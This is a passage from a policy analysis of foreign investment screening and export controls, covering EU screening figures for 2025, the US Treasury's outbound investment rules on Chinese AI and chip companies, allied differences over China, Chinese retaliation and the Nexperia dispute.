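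The public learns far less than governments do about the investments being screened. In its *Fifth Annual Report on the screening of foreign direct investments* (2025), the European Commission maintained that transparency about individual transactions was neither possible nor appropriate. Outsiders can therefore rarely judge whether screening decisions were right, even when they know how many were made.

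### Two chip takeovers that American objections stopped

Some takeovers become public because one of the companies must inform its shareholders. In 2016 Fujian Grand Chip, a Chinese investment fund, offered about €670 million for Aixtron, a German maker of machines that deposit thin layers of material on wafers. It bid through a company it had set up in Germany. The German economics ministry cleared the purchase in September but withdrew the clearance in October and reopened the review. The German press reported that American intelligence had warned the German government about military uses of the machines.

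CFIUS had jurisdiction over Aixtron's American subsidiary and recommended prohibiting its sale. On 2 December President Obama barred the fund from buying the subsidiary. He had no power over the rest of Aixtron, but the fund gave up the whole offer within days.

The other case involved South Korea. In March 2021 Wise Road Capital, a Chinese private equity firm, agreed to pay about $1.4 billion for Magnachip, which makes chips that control phone and television screens. Magnachip did its research and manufacturing in South Korea, but its parent company was incorporated in Delaware and listed in New York. The companies had not filed with CFIUS, so the committee asked them to. It also ordered them not to complete the sale, and in August told them it had found risks to national security. They abandoned the sale in December. South Korea had meanwhile classed some of Magnachip's display technology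 as nationally important and begun its own review, but the American objection ended the deal before that review finished.

Allied concerns changed the outcome in both cases, mainly through American jurisdiction rather than consultation. The United States had jurisdiction over a California subsidiary in the German case and a Delaware parent company in the South Korean one. Without it, American officials could only have warned Germany or South Korea. Germany did reopen the Aixtron case because of the reported intelligence, which suggests that a warning with specific evidence can be enough to delay a sale.

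### The Commission's figures for 2025

The Commission published its sixth annual report on screening on 14 October 2026. Member states handled 4,773 cases in 2025, up 52 percent from 3,136 the year before, according to A&O Shearman's *FDI Screening Reaches EU-wide Coverage As Cooperation Activity Hits Record High* (2026). Authorities formally screened 38 percent of them and closed the rest after an initial look.

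| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| National cases | 3,136 | 4,773 |
| Decided after formal screening: cleared unconditionally | 86% | 87% |
| Cleared with conditions | 9% | 9% |
| Prohibited | 1% | 1% |
| Withdrawn before a decision | 4% | 3% |
| Notifications to the cooperation mechanism | 477 | 667 |
| Notifications the Commission examined in depth | 8% | 12% |
| Notifications that drew comments from member states | 3% | 6% |

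The 12 percent is a share of the 667 notifications, not of all national cases, and comes to about 80 investments. The Commission issued an opinion on fewer than 2 percent of notifications, or 13 at most. More member states are using the mechanism to comment on each other's cases, with the share rising from about a third to 57 percent. But Austria, France, Italy and Spain sent 65 percent of the notifications, and six countries sent none.

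Very few of these cases concerned chips. Eversheds Sutherland's *FDI In Europe* (2026) gives enough detail for a rough estimate:

1. The Commission examined about 80 notifications in depth, and 53 percent of them, about 42, were in manufacturing.
2. Critical technology was the reason in 37 percent of those, or about 16.
3. Semiconductors made up 12 percent of the critical technology cases, or about two.

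The same calculation for 2024, when the semiconductor share was 21 percent, also gives about two. The share fell because the Commission examined more aerospace cases, so the drop is not evidence that foreign interest in European chip companies declined.

Chinese investors, including those from Hong Kong, accounted for 7 percent of notifications, down from 9 percent. Their notifications still rose slightly, from about 43 to about 47, because the total grew.

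### Why a low prohibition rate proves little

The Commission takes the low rate of prohibitions as a sign that the EU remains open and that member states block only investments whose risks they cannot reduce in another way. The rate is consistent with that, but it could be just as low if screening worked badly. For example, a country that screens 1,000 investments and prohibits 10 has a prohibition rate of 1 percent whether those 10 were the only dangerous investments or officials missed another 40.

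The rate also depends on who files. Sweden requires notification so broadly that it received 1,987 filings in 2025, about two-fifths of the EU total. Jones Day counted three prohibitions and six conditional approvals among the 3,362 notifications received by mid-January 2026 under Sweden's law of December 2023. Most of those investors were unlikely to pose a threat. Even excluding Sweden, 35 percent of EU cases were outside the scope of the national rules, possibly because investors filed as a precaution.

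Counts of prohibitions miss some effects of screening. An investor that expects a refusal may not bid, or may withdraw when officials start asking questions, so the 3 percent of cases that were withdrawn probably include some that would have been refused. Other investors accept conditions. In 2025 the Dutch government replaced an earlier prohibition with a conditional approval, so the purchase now counts as approved. The effect on Dutch security depends on the conditions and on whether anyone checks that the buyer meets them.

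A country that refuses no foreign investments for a year may still block the next sensitive one. Belgium's screening commission received 191 filings in the 12 months to June 2026 and refused none. Soon afterwards it blocked a group controlled by a Chinese company from buying a Belgian provider of offshore helicopter services, according to Mondaq's *Belgian FDI Screening In Year Three* (2026).

Following individual investments for several years would give better evidence of whether technology leaked after approvals and what happened to companies whose buyers the government refused. Screening authorities have much of that information and could let independent researchers study old cases confidentially and publish only the totals.

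### Effects on investment

Critics worry that screening drives away harmless investors along with dangerous ones. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Key Takeaways From The Commission's Sixth Annual Report* (2026) reports that the combined number of foreign acquisitions and greenfield projects in the EU rose by 0.2 percent in 2025. Acquisitions, which screening affects most, grew by 4 percent, while greenfield investment fell by 4.3 percent. If screening were the main influence, one would expect the opposite. But interest rates, energy prices and tariffs also changed, and acquisitions might have grown faster without screening.

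Research on the United States has found a clearer effect. The finance researchers David Godsell, Ugur Lel and Darius Miller reported in 2023 that foreign takeovers of American companies in security-sensitive industries declined after Congress strengthened CFIUS in 2007. The takeovers that did not happen could include both purchases the government wanted to prevent and harmless ones whose buyers did not want the delay, and researchers cannot tell how many were of each kind from a count of takeovers alone.

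Delay is the burden that governments can most easily reduce. The Dutch authority took 37 days on average in 2025, while lawyers at Jones Day say that French reviews ending in conditions often take four to five months. A small chip designer that is running out of money may not survive a wait that long, and 26 percent of the investments notified to the EU mechanism in 2025 were worth less than €10 million. The regulation allows a faster decision in exceptional cases, such as saving the target from bankruptcy, but only if security or public order requires it. Clearer guidance on which investments need a filing would help more companies than this exception does and leave officials more time for the few cases that involve sensitive technology.

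## Controls on investment in Chinese technology companies

A venture capital firm that buys part of a start-up usually gives it more than money. *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products*, the U.S. Treasury Department's final rule on outbound investment, lists management help, introductions to investors and skilled staff, access to markets, and the standing that a well-known backer brings. An American who joins the board of a Chinese AI company needs a licence to give it controlled technology, but not to recommend a chief engineer or introduce a customer.

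### What the American rule forbids

President Biden's August 2023 order covered investment in chips, quantum technology and AI in China, including Hong Kong and Macau, according to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Program*. The Treasury's rule, in force since January 2025, bans some investments and requires investors to report others within 30 days of completing them. Unlike CFIUS, the Treasury does not review each deal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026). Investors have to work out for themselves which category a deal falls into.

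The category depends on what the Chinese company develops or makes. Pillsbury's *Prohibited and notifiable transactions* sets out the AI tests. The last column shows what the Treasury proposed in October 2026.

| What the Chinese company does | Current rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Develops AI only for military, intelligence or mass surveillance use, or intends it for such use | Banned | Banned |
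| Trains an AI model with more than 10²⁵ operations (10²⁴ if it uses mainly biological sequence data) | Banned | Banned |
| Trains an AI model with more than 10²³ operations, or develops AI for certain uses such as controlling robots | Must be reported | Banned |
| Develops other AI | Not covered | Banned |
| Makes advanced chips, chip design software or certain chipmaking equipment | Banned | Banned |
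| Designs, makes or packages other chips | Must be reported | Mostly must be reported |

The thresholds for chip factories match those BIS first used in October 2022. American investors therefore cannot finance a new Chinese factory if American toolmakers would need a licence to supply it.

The rule exempts investments in publicly traded shares, provided the investor gets no more than the usual rights of a small shareholder. It also exempts investments of up to $2 million made as a passive partner in an investment fund, and larger ones if the fund promises by contract not to use the money for a banned deal.

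### An invented venture investment

Suppose a Californian venture fund offers $20 million for a tenth of a private Shanghai start-up, along with a seat on its board. The start-up has trained a language model for customer service. The model has 30 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training), and the company trained it on 5 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A common approximation gives the computing power this took:

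Training operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

1. The fund is American, so the rule applies to it. It would also have to report the deal if it invested through a subsidiary it controls in the Cayman Islands.
2. The start-up has its headquarters in Shanghai, so it counts as Chinese. A Singapore company would also count if Chinese investors owned at least half of it.
3. The fund is buying shares in a private company, so the exemption for listed shares does not apply.
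4. Training took 6 × 30 billion × 5 trillion, or 9 × 10²³ operations. This is above the reporting threshold and below the ban.
5. The fund may invest, but it must notify the Treasury within 30 days of completion.

If the start-up had used 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the rule would ban the investment. If it had used 5 × 10²², the fund would not have to report the deal, unless the start-up intended the model for one of the listed uses.

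The fund cannot avoid the rule by not asking about training. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024) lets the department treat an investor that fails to make "a reasonable and diligent inquiry" as having known the facts. The maximum fine is twice the value of the transaction or $377,700, whichever is greater, so the Treasury could fine the fund up to $40 million if it failed to report the deal.

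### The 2025 statute and the proposed AI ban

A later president could have withdrawn Biden's order, but Congress wrote the programme into law on 18 December 2025. The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, part of that year's defence bill, runs for seven years. It adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems (vehicles that fly at more than five times the speed of sound) to the technologies covered, and extends the programme to Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela under its former government. It also covers companies that Chinese firms or Communist Party members direct or control, even if they own less than half of the company.

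The US Treasury proposed detailed rules on 22 October 2026 and gave the public until 7 December to comment. The COINS Act calls for final rules by 13 March 2027, and the current rules apply until the new ones take effect, according to K&L Gates' *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026).

The biggest change concerns AI, which the proposal calls "super intelligence" because of a presidential order on terminology. The Treasury would drop the computing thresholds and the tests of intended use, and ban covered investments in any Chinese company that develops AI. In the example above, the Californian fund could no longer invest, however small the model. In *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026), Holland & Knight expects the ban to apply to most China-based companies that sell a product using AI, even if they built it on another company's model.

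The Treasury argues that no single threshold can now separate advanced models from others, and that military and civilian uses have become harder to tell apart. This is a reasonable objection to the thresholds, because better methods often let developers get more from the same computing power. But it doesn't show that an AI scheduling tool for dentists is a security risk. K&L Gates notes that the statute lets the Treasury set technical limits and does not require a complete ban. A reporting requirement for the less sensitive companies would have kept officials informed about them, whereas under a ban officials would learn mostly about deals that break the rules.

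The proposal would also ban investment in much of Chinese biotechnology and in makers of high-bandwidth memory, for which it would use the same density threshold as BIS. Investors could for the first time ask the Treasury whether it considers a deal prohibited, though the answer would not bind the Treasury. Listed shares would stay exempt.

### The first enforcement cases

In July 2026, the Treasury fined the American company Amidi $200,000 for not reporting that its Chinese fund had invested $92,478 in Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI for robots. It announced the fine, its first under the outbound investment rule, on 7 October. According to National Law Review's *Treasury Announces First Civil Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026), officials found the deal through their own monitoring and did not suggest that the investment itself was illegal. They did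 not say which part of the rule required a report. *Treasury’s First Outbound Investment Penalty* (2026), a law firm's article in Legal 500, suggests it was the entry on robots.

The legal maximum was $377,700, because twice the value of Amidi's investment is less than that, and the fine was about 53 percent of the maximum. This is a severe penalty for a missing form, and it gives small investors a reason to comply. But a single reporting case is little evidence of how well the Treasury can detect banned deals.

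In May 2025, the Treasury reportedly questioned the American venture firm Benchmark about a $75 million investment round in Manus, which makes an AI agent, according to Mondaq's *Outbound enforcement has started*. Manus had built its agent on other companies' models, which made a test based on training difficult to apply. The proposed rule would resolve this difficulty, because extending the capability of another company's model would count as developing AI. The rule could also cover a company registered outside China if its managers ran it mainly from China.

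The Treasury received about 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months, according to National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The Treasury expects the new rules to cover about 200 transactions a year. Officials started from around 300 investments over three years, then added an allowance for deals that investors might not have reported, according to the Tribune's *US Treasury proposes expanding investment curbs on Chinese AI, biotech firms* (2026), which relays a report by The Epoch Times. The allowance roughly doubled the estimate, from about 100 deals a year to about 200.

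Congress authorised up to $150 million to run the programme, but the Treasury had asked for less than $10 million and seven new staff, according to Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026). A simple ban may suit a small office, because its staff would not have to check how each model was trained.

### What the allies have done

The COINS Act directs the administration to encourage similar programmes abroad. The European Union has begun by collecting information. In Recommendation 2025/63, issued on 15 January 2025, the European Commission asked member states to review their companies' investments outside the EU in semiconductors, AI and quantum technology. The review goes back to the start of 2021 and includes takeovers, joint ventures, new factories and laboratories, venture capital, and transfers of assets such as patents.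 Governments were to send the Commission a progress report by 15 July 2025 and a full report by 30 June 2026.

The recommendation does not name China, ban any investment or oblige member states to take part. The Commission had said in a 2024 white paper that it lacked the data to judge how serious the problem was. The full reports were meant to help the Commission and member states decide whether the EU needed to act, so the June 2026 deadline brought no restriction into force.

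A binding law would take much longer. The new EU regulation on inbound screening entered into force about two and a half years after the Commission proposed it. At that pace, an outbound law proposed in July 2026 would enter into force around the end of 2028. Member states could act sooner under national law, but the EU treaties protect capital movements to countries outside the Union as well as within it, so a government would have to justify its restrictions on grounds such as public security. An investor could also try to avoid those restrictions by investing through a company in another member state.

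The United Kingdom has no separate outbound programme. The government explained in guidance published in May 2024 that its National Security and Investment Act can apply to some outward investments, for example when a British company transfers technology to a joint venture abroad. The government can then review the deal individually, which the American programme does not allow. A British fund that buys shares in a Shanghai start-up with no British business would normally fall outside the Act.

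Japan's foreign exchange law requires advance notice of outward investment in a few industries, including arms, narcotics, leather and fishing. The list reflects older concerns and does not include AI or ordinary chipmaking. Taiwan goes much further by requiring its companies to get government approval to invest in mainland China, and it has long used this power to keep its most advanced chip production at home.

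The Group of Seven leaders agreed at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023 that measures on outbound investment "could be important to complement existing tools" for controlling exports and inbound investment. The statement gave the United States some diplomatic support three months before Biden's order, but it did not commit any member to adopt such measures.

The American rule gives allies an incentive to address the same risks under their own laws, because the Treasury can exempt certain transactions involving people or companies from countries that do so. This resembles the exemption from the foreign direct product rule for countries with their own equipment controls. The Treasury's programme page describes how it can designate a country but lists none.

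### How another investor can take over

American business groups worry that foreign firms will take the opportunities American firms have to give up, according to the Congressional Research Service. Suppose the Shanghai start-up is raising $50 million, with $20 million from the Californian fund, $15 million from a French fund and $15 million from Chinese investors. When the proposed rule takes effect, the Californian fund withdraws, the French fund raises its investment to $25 million and a Japanese company invests $5 million. The start-up still receives $45 million, 10 percent less than planned, and the Californian fund has no stake in it.

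The American rule would still limit some of the help Americans could give the French fund. An American partner at the fund would have to stay out of the decision to invest. An American pension fund putting $10 million into the French fund would need a promise that none of its money would go to the start-up. But the French fund could invest other people's money in the start-up, appoint its own board member and introduce the start-up to its contacts. The outbound programme has no equivalent of the foreign direct product rule that would apply to French capital.

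A replacement investor may be less useful than the original, because a fund with long experience of building AI companies can offer advice that a wealthy newcomer cannot. If the experienced funds are mostly American, the United States can achieve more by restricting investment alone than by restricting exports of chipmaking machines alone. But European and Japanese funds also hire experienced people, and Chinese investors have now backed several generations of technology companies.

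### Does China lack money or know-how?

Supporters of outbound controls disagree about whether it matters more to withhold money or know-how from China. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research group, argues that capital can speed up military technology "just as surely as technology transfer can", as quoted in KSAT's *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026). The Treasury bases its case more on the help that comes with the money. If China lacks capital, the exemption for listed shares is a large gap, which some members of Congress want to close. The exemption does little harm if China lacks know-how, because people who buy shares on an exchange rarely advise the company.

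The most detailed data on American investment in Chinese AI come from a 2023 study by Emily Weinstein and Ngor Luong of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They found 2,299 investments in Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2021. Americans took part in 401 of them, or 17 percent. Those deals raised $40.2 billion, or 37 percent of the $110 billion total. Americans supplied only part of the $40.2 billion, because Chinese and other investors contributed to many of the same deals.

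In the same study, deals with an American investor raised about $100 million on average, compared with about $37 million for the rest. American backing may have attracted other investors, as the Treasury's argument would suggest, or American funds may have preferred larger and more successful companies that would have raised a lot of money anyway. Averages alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the study does not give matching figures for European or Japanese investors.

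American venture investment in China fell from $32.9 billion in 2021 to $9.7 billion in 2022, before there were any rules restricting it, according to PitchBook data that Reuters reported in August 2023. Investors were already worried about China's economy, Beijing's treatment of technology companies and relations with Washington. The Treasury's later rule therefore explains at most part of the overall decline in investment.

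China's chip industry does not appear to be short of money. In May 2024 the government set up the third phase of its national chip fund with 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. That is more than all Chinese AI deals with American investors raised in seven years. Chip factories have had more trouble getting machines and experienced engineers than money, so a ban on American investment probably adds little to the export controls they already face.

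Young AI companies are more likely to need foreign money because state funds tend to avoid risky start-ups, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek built its best-known models with money from its parent, a Chinese hedge fund. Others can raise money on the stock market, as the Shanghai developer MiniMax did when it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. An American who buys those shares on the exchange usually pays another shareholder, not MiniMax, but strong demand raises the share price, which makes it cheaper for the company to raise money later.

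This evidence supports restricting active investors in private AI companies more strongly than it supports restricting capital in general. Researchers could test this by comparing the later hiring, customers and fundraising of Chinese start-ups that lost an American investor with those of similar start-ups that never had one. Notifications to the Treasury would help with such a study, but a ban on all AI investment would end most of these notifications.

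## Unequal costs, Chinese retaliation and the Nexperia case

Allied governments can agree that China should not have the most advanced chips and still disagree about the rules, because a rule that does little harm to one country's economy may cause another to lose some of its best customers. They also differ on how dangerous China is compared with other threats. China can add to the harm by retaliating against any government it chooses.

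### How much the companies sell to China

China accounted for 29.1 percent of ASML's total net sales in 2025, down from 36.1 percent in 2024, according to the company's annual report. Some press reports instead give 33 or 27 percent. The 33 percent is China's share of net system sales, which exclude service and upgrades, according to TrendForce's *ASML Posts Record €9.7B Q4 Revenue* (2026). Caixin Global's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026) wrongly describes it as a share of total sales. The 27 percent probably comes from a single quarter, since Taipei Times (2025) reported 27 percent for the second quarter and 42 percent for the third.

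Together, the two annual figures show roughly how much ASML earns from servicing and upgrading machines in China:

1. Total net sales were €32.7 billion, according to ASML's *Financial performance*. China's 29.1 percent comes to about €9.5 billion.
2. Net system sales were €24.5 billion. China's 33 percent comes to about €8.1 billion.
3. The difference, about €1.4 billion, is service and upgrades in China. That is about 4 percent of ASML's total sales.

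ChinaTalk claims that servicing in China can bring an allied company as much as 25 percent of its income. That looks much too high for ASML, whose service and upgrades in all countries together made up 25 percent of its sales.

ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its total sales in 2026, according to International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026), though Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is 'Pretty Low'* (2026) describes the 20 percent as a share of systems revenue. If it is a share of total sales, which ASML now expects to reach €44 billion to €45 billion, sales to China would be about €9 billion, only 5 to 7 percent less than in 2025. ASML (2025) had predicted a significant decline. China's share is falling much more than the amount Chinese customers spend because ASML's sales elsewhere have grown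 so fast.

The forecast may also be too low. In July 2025 ASML expected China's share to be about 25 percent that year, but the actual share was well above that. China accounted for 23 percent of its equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

The other large toolmakers depend on China to a similar degree.

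| Company | Earlier share of sales from China | Later share |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | 36% (2024) | 29% (2025) |
| Tokyo Electron | 43% (October to December 2024) | 34% (January to March 2025) |
| Applied Materials | 37% (year to October 2024) | 30% (year to October 2025) |
| Lam Research | 42% (year to June 2024) | 34% (year to June 2025) |
| KLA | 43% (year to June 2024) | 33% (year to June 2025) |

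Tokyo Electron's figures, from AllMind's *TOELY Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, cover single quarters, so they are a less reliable guide to a whole year. Even so, the table does not show that European and Japanese toolmakers have far more to lose in China than American ones. They differ in which sales new rules would take away. The American companies gave up sales to advanced Chinese factories in 2022 and now sell mainly to older ones. ASML and Tokyo Electron still sell to the advanced factories, and closer alignment would mainly reduce those sales.

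The share of sales made in China is a poor measure of Samsung's and SK Hynix's exposure because both companies also manufacture there. Their Chinese factories make roughly a third or more of Samsung's flash storage and of SK Hynix's DRAM, according to industry estimates. Neither company can move its factories the way a toolmaker can redirect its next machine to another customer.

Losing Chinese orders would also hurt ASML less now than in 2025. It expects demand to exceed its planned supply in 2027 and 2028, so it could sell some of the machines elsewhere. But most of its growth comes from EUV machines, which China cannot buy. Chinese customers buy DUV machines, and demand for those outside China was weak in 2025.

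### Different views of the threat

The United States treats China as its main military rival. European governments share some of its concerns, but most put Russia first. In their 2022 strategy, NATO members called Russia the "most significant and direct threat" to their security and described China as a challenge to their interests. Zhang reports that the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, raised China's role in enabling Russia to continue its war in Ukraine when he visited Beijing in November 2026. A government that wants China to stop helping Russia may hesitate to start a dispute over chipmaking machines, or it may decide that China should get fewer of them because of that help.

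The Netherlands also worries about its own chip industry. In July 2026, the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies and the China Knowledge Network compared three strategic Dutch sectors and found that semiconductors faced the greatest risk of Chinese interference, including cyber espionage and economic pressure. Investment screening and better security at Dutch companies would address that risk more directly than an export ban.

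Japan is closer to the American view. Its 2022 security strategy calls China the country's greatest strategic challenge, but China is also Japan's largest trading partner. South Korea's most immediate military threat is North Korea, and Seoul wants China's help in restraining Pyongyang.

American tariffs have made agreement harder. In 2025 the Trump administration raised tariffs on goods from the EU, Japan and South Korea while asking their governments to restrict sales to China. In January 2026 it threatened further tariffs on eight European countries, including the Netherlands, during a dispute over Greenland, then withdrew the threat within days. A government that expects such treatment has less reason to give up Chinese customers to keep good relations with Washington.

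China has also put pressure on the same governments. After the American tariffs of April 2025, its commerce ministry promised countermeasures against any country that made a deal with the United States at China's expense. Tan (2026) concludes in *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination* that Europe cannot avoid Chinese retaliation if it works with Washington and must be willing to bear the cost. Tan also warns that allies will stop cooperating if the United States keeps imposing costs on them without consulting them.

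### How China retaliates

China's strongest means of retaliation is its control over raw materials. It produces almost all the world's newly extracted gallium, a metal used in radar and power chips. It also refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals used in strong magnets and many precision machines. Since 2023 it has often restricted exports of these materials soon after another country took a measure against it.

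| Date | Chinese measure | What came shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Announces export licences for gallium and germanium | The Netherlands publishes its first list of chipmaking equipment |
| December 2024 | Bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | New American chip controls, one day earlier |
| April 2025 | Requires licences for seven rare earths | American tariffs |
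| October 2025 | Extends rare earth controls to some goods made abroad | American rule on affiliates of listed companies |

China cited national security to justify these controls, and officials must have prepared some of them well in advance. The dates still suggest that China timed them as retaliation. The October 2025 rules resembled American ones in that they would have required a foreign company to get a Chinese licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. China suspended those rules after a truce with the United States at the end of that month.

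Restricting raw material exports also hurts China, because its mines and refineries lose sales and customers look for other suppliers. But a factory can run out of magnets in weeks, while a new refinery takes years to build. Several carmakers and their suppliers stopped production lines in 2025 while they waited for Chinese export licences.

China can also restrict access to its own market. In May 2023 it told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from Micron, the American memory chip maker, after a cybersecurity review.

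A third method is to punish companies for obeying foreign export controls. According to Zhang, regulations that Beijing issued in April 2026 let Chinese authorities freeze assets, restrict imports and exports, and impose fines when foreign companies help implement foreign laws that China considers improperly applied beyond national borders. Later that month the commerce ministry said it would assess the MATCH Act and take any countermeasures it considered necessary. ASML warns investors that such countermeasures could leave it with conflicting legal duties.

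If ASML refused to repair a machine in Shanghai because the US government had denied a licence, China could treat this as obedience to an American law applied outside the United States, and fine the company or freeze its Chinese assets. China would have a weaker argument if the Dutch government refused to license a spare part, because every country controls exports from its own territory. But that would not protect ASML if China decided to punish it anyway.

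### Punishing one ally at a time

A Chinese licence requirement can apply to every country and still hurt only one, because officials can, for example, approve German orders while delaying Dutch ones. China can also restrict exports to a single country by name. In January 2026 it banned exports of dual-use items to military users in Japan after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi spoke about a possible conflict over Taiwan.

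Chinese retaliation against one ally gives the others a reason to stay quiet. They risk punishment themselves if they support the target, and their companies may take over its business in China if they stay out of the dispute. A government deciding whether to match an American control therefore has to consider whether it would face China's response alone.

Allies could reduce that risk by sharing the cost of retaliation. Suppose the Netherlands lost all of ASML's Chinese sales, about €9 billion a year. Tan puts the American economy at about $30 trillion and those of its allies at about $35 trillion combined. The Netherlands accounts for roughly 2 percent of the total, so if every country paid in proportion to the size of its economy, the Dutch share would be less than €0.2 billion a year. The compensation needed would be smaller, since ASML would lose less in profits than in sales and could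 sell some machines elsewhere.

No such arrangement exists. Taxpayers in other countries would object to compensating ASML, one of Europe's most valuable companies, and officials would struggle to separate sales lost to retaliation from sales lost to Chinese competitors. Governments subsidise their own chip industries mainly to get factories built at home. In 2024 the Dutch government promised €2.5 billion for housing, transport and training around Eindhoven to persuade ASML to keep growing there. This support is not tied to the company's losses in China.

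The G7 set up a Coordination Platform on Economic Coercion in 2023. Its members use it to share information and discuss responses, but it has no compensation fund and does not oblige them to act. The EU could use its Anti-Coercion Instrument against China or the United States but has not done so.

Tan proposes a stronger commitment, under which all members would respond to an attack on one member's trade by restricting exports of goods that China cannot easily replace, such as machine tools and aircraft parts. He also wants allies to invest jointly in chip packaging plants outside China. The United States and the EU buy more than 30 percent of China's exports, which gives them considerable bargaining power if they act together. But he accepts that the threat would work only if every member carried it out. A country that sells machine tools would lose more than one that sells none, so the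 costs would again be unequal.

### The 50 percent rule

BIS issued its Affiliates Rule on 29 September 2025. Until then, a subsidiary of a company on the Entity List was free of the parent's restrictions unless BIS listed it separately. Under the rule, the restrictions also apply to any foreign company in which listed organisations own at least 50 percent. The test is ownership, as National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains:

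- If one listed company owns 30 percent of a business and another owns 20 percent, their stakes add up to 50 percent and the rule applies.
- If a listed company owns half of a holding company that owns half of a Dutch chipmaker, the rule applies to the chipmaker, although the listed company's indirect share is only a quarter.
- If a listed company owns 49 percent and appoints most of the board, the rule does not automatically apply.

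If a subsidiary's owners face different restrictions, the strictest ones apply to the subsidiary, even if they come from the smaller shareholder, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). An exporter that knows a listed company owns part of a customer must find out how large the stake is or apply for a licence.

A company in an allied country could therefore lose its American supplies because of who owned it, regardless of how its own government judged the risk.

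The United States suspended the rule in return for China suspending its new rare earth restrictions, and extended the suspension when the two countries extended their trade truce. The requirements will return after 10 January 2027 unless BIS acts again, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). The timetable for a rule that affects European companies therefore depends on talks between Washington and Beijing.

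### What happened at Nexperia

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands, makes simple, inexpensive chips for airbags, lights and power systems in cars. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it in 2018. Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, became Nexperia's chief executive. More than 70 percent of Nexperia's chips go through China for assembly, testing or packaging.

BIS added Wingtech to the Entity List in December 2024, before the Dutch government intervened at Nexperia. According to court documents cited by Tan, Dutch officials told Nexperia that it might be exempted from the American restrictions if it removed Zhang. The Dutch government therefore knew that the rule was coming and that Washington objected to the company's leadership.

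On 30 September 2025, one day after BIS issued the rule, the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law on the availability of goods in emergencies. His order let the government block or reverse Nexperia's decisions but did not transfer ownership. Ordinary production continued.

The government announced the order on 12 October. It cited serious management failures that threatened to remove important technology and production from Europe, and said it wanted to make sure Nexperia's chips would be available in an emergency. Karremans told parliament that Zhang had been improperly moving production assets, money and intellectual property to a foreign company he owned. The government denied acting under American pressure.

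Nexperia's executives took a separate case to the Enterprise Chamber, the division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles company disputes. They complained, among other things, that Nexperia had ordered about $200 million of wafers from a Shanghai factory owned by Zhang, far more than it needed. In early October the court suspended Zhang and put the voting rights in Wingtech's shares under independent management. The court made both decisions, though Tan attributes them to the Dutch government.

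On 4 October China's commerce ministry barred Nexperia's Chinese unit and its subcontractors from exporting certain finished chips. Carmakers could not quickly switch to other chips, because they must test and approve each replacement part. Volkswagen and Volvo warned of factory closures. Honda and other companies stopped making some cars, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*.

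Presidents Trump and Xi agreed their truce on 30 October. Two days later China said it would allow some exports, and on 19 November Karremans suspended his order as a "show of goodwill". Chips began to leave China again, but Nexperia's Chinese unit accused the Dutch headquarters of stopping wafer shipments, and headquarters said the unit was ignoring its instructions. European carmakers did not find a way around the shortage until January 2026, according to Tan.

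In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a formal investigation of Nexperia and kept Zhang suspended. It found that "a conflict of interest has been handled without due care". It also found signs that he had responded to the threat of sanctions by changing the company's strategy without internal consultation, and that he had broken agreements with the economics ministry and restricted the powers of European managers. These findings were grounds for an investigation, not a final ruling of mismanagement. The court also left the interim leadership in place, and Nexperia welcomed the decision, according to Evertiq's *Dutch court orders investigation into Nexperia governance* (2026). Wingtech's lawyers had opposed an investigation, describing Zhang as a successful businessman trying to guide the company through political trouble.

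Courts in both countries have since taken measures against the other side. In late August 2026, a court in Dongguan, in southern China, froze about 2.14 billion yuan of assets held by Nexperia and a related Dutch company, along with Nexperia's shares in four Chinese subsidiaries, according to the state newspaper Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026). Nexperia said the freeze would not affect its daily operations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*.

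On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech said that it would appeal and that the ruling had no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* reported that Wingtech's shares had lost more than 70 percent of their value during the year. At the start of December 2026 Wingtech still owned Nexperia but did not control its headquarters, and the headquarters had not regained full control of the Chinese business.

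### Would better coordination have prevented it?

Tan blames much of the damage on the sudden introduction of the 50 percent rule and argues that a prepared joint response could have deterred China. The timing supports part of this argument, since the Dutch minister acted within a day of the rule and Washington had for months linked an exemption to Zhang's removal. Even the court's findings about Zhang refer to the threat of sanctions. If the United States had given Nexperia a year's exemption while the Dutch investigated its management, the minister would have had less reason to hurry.

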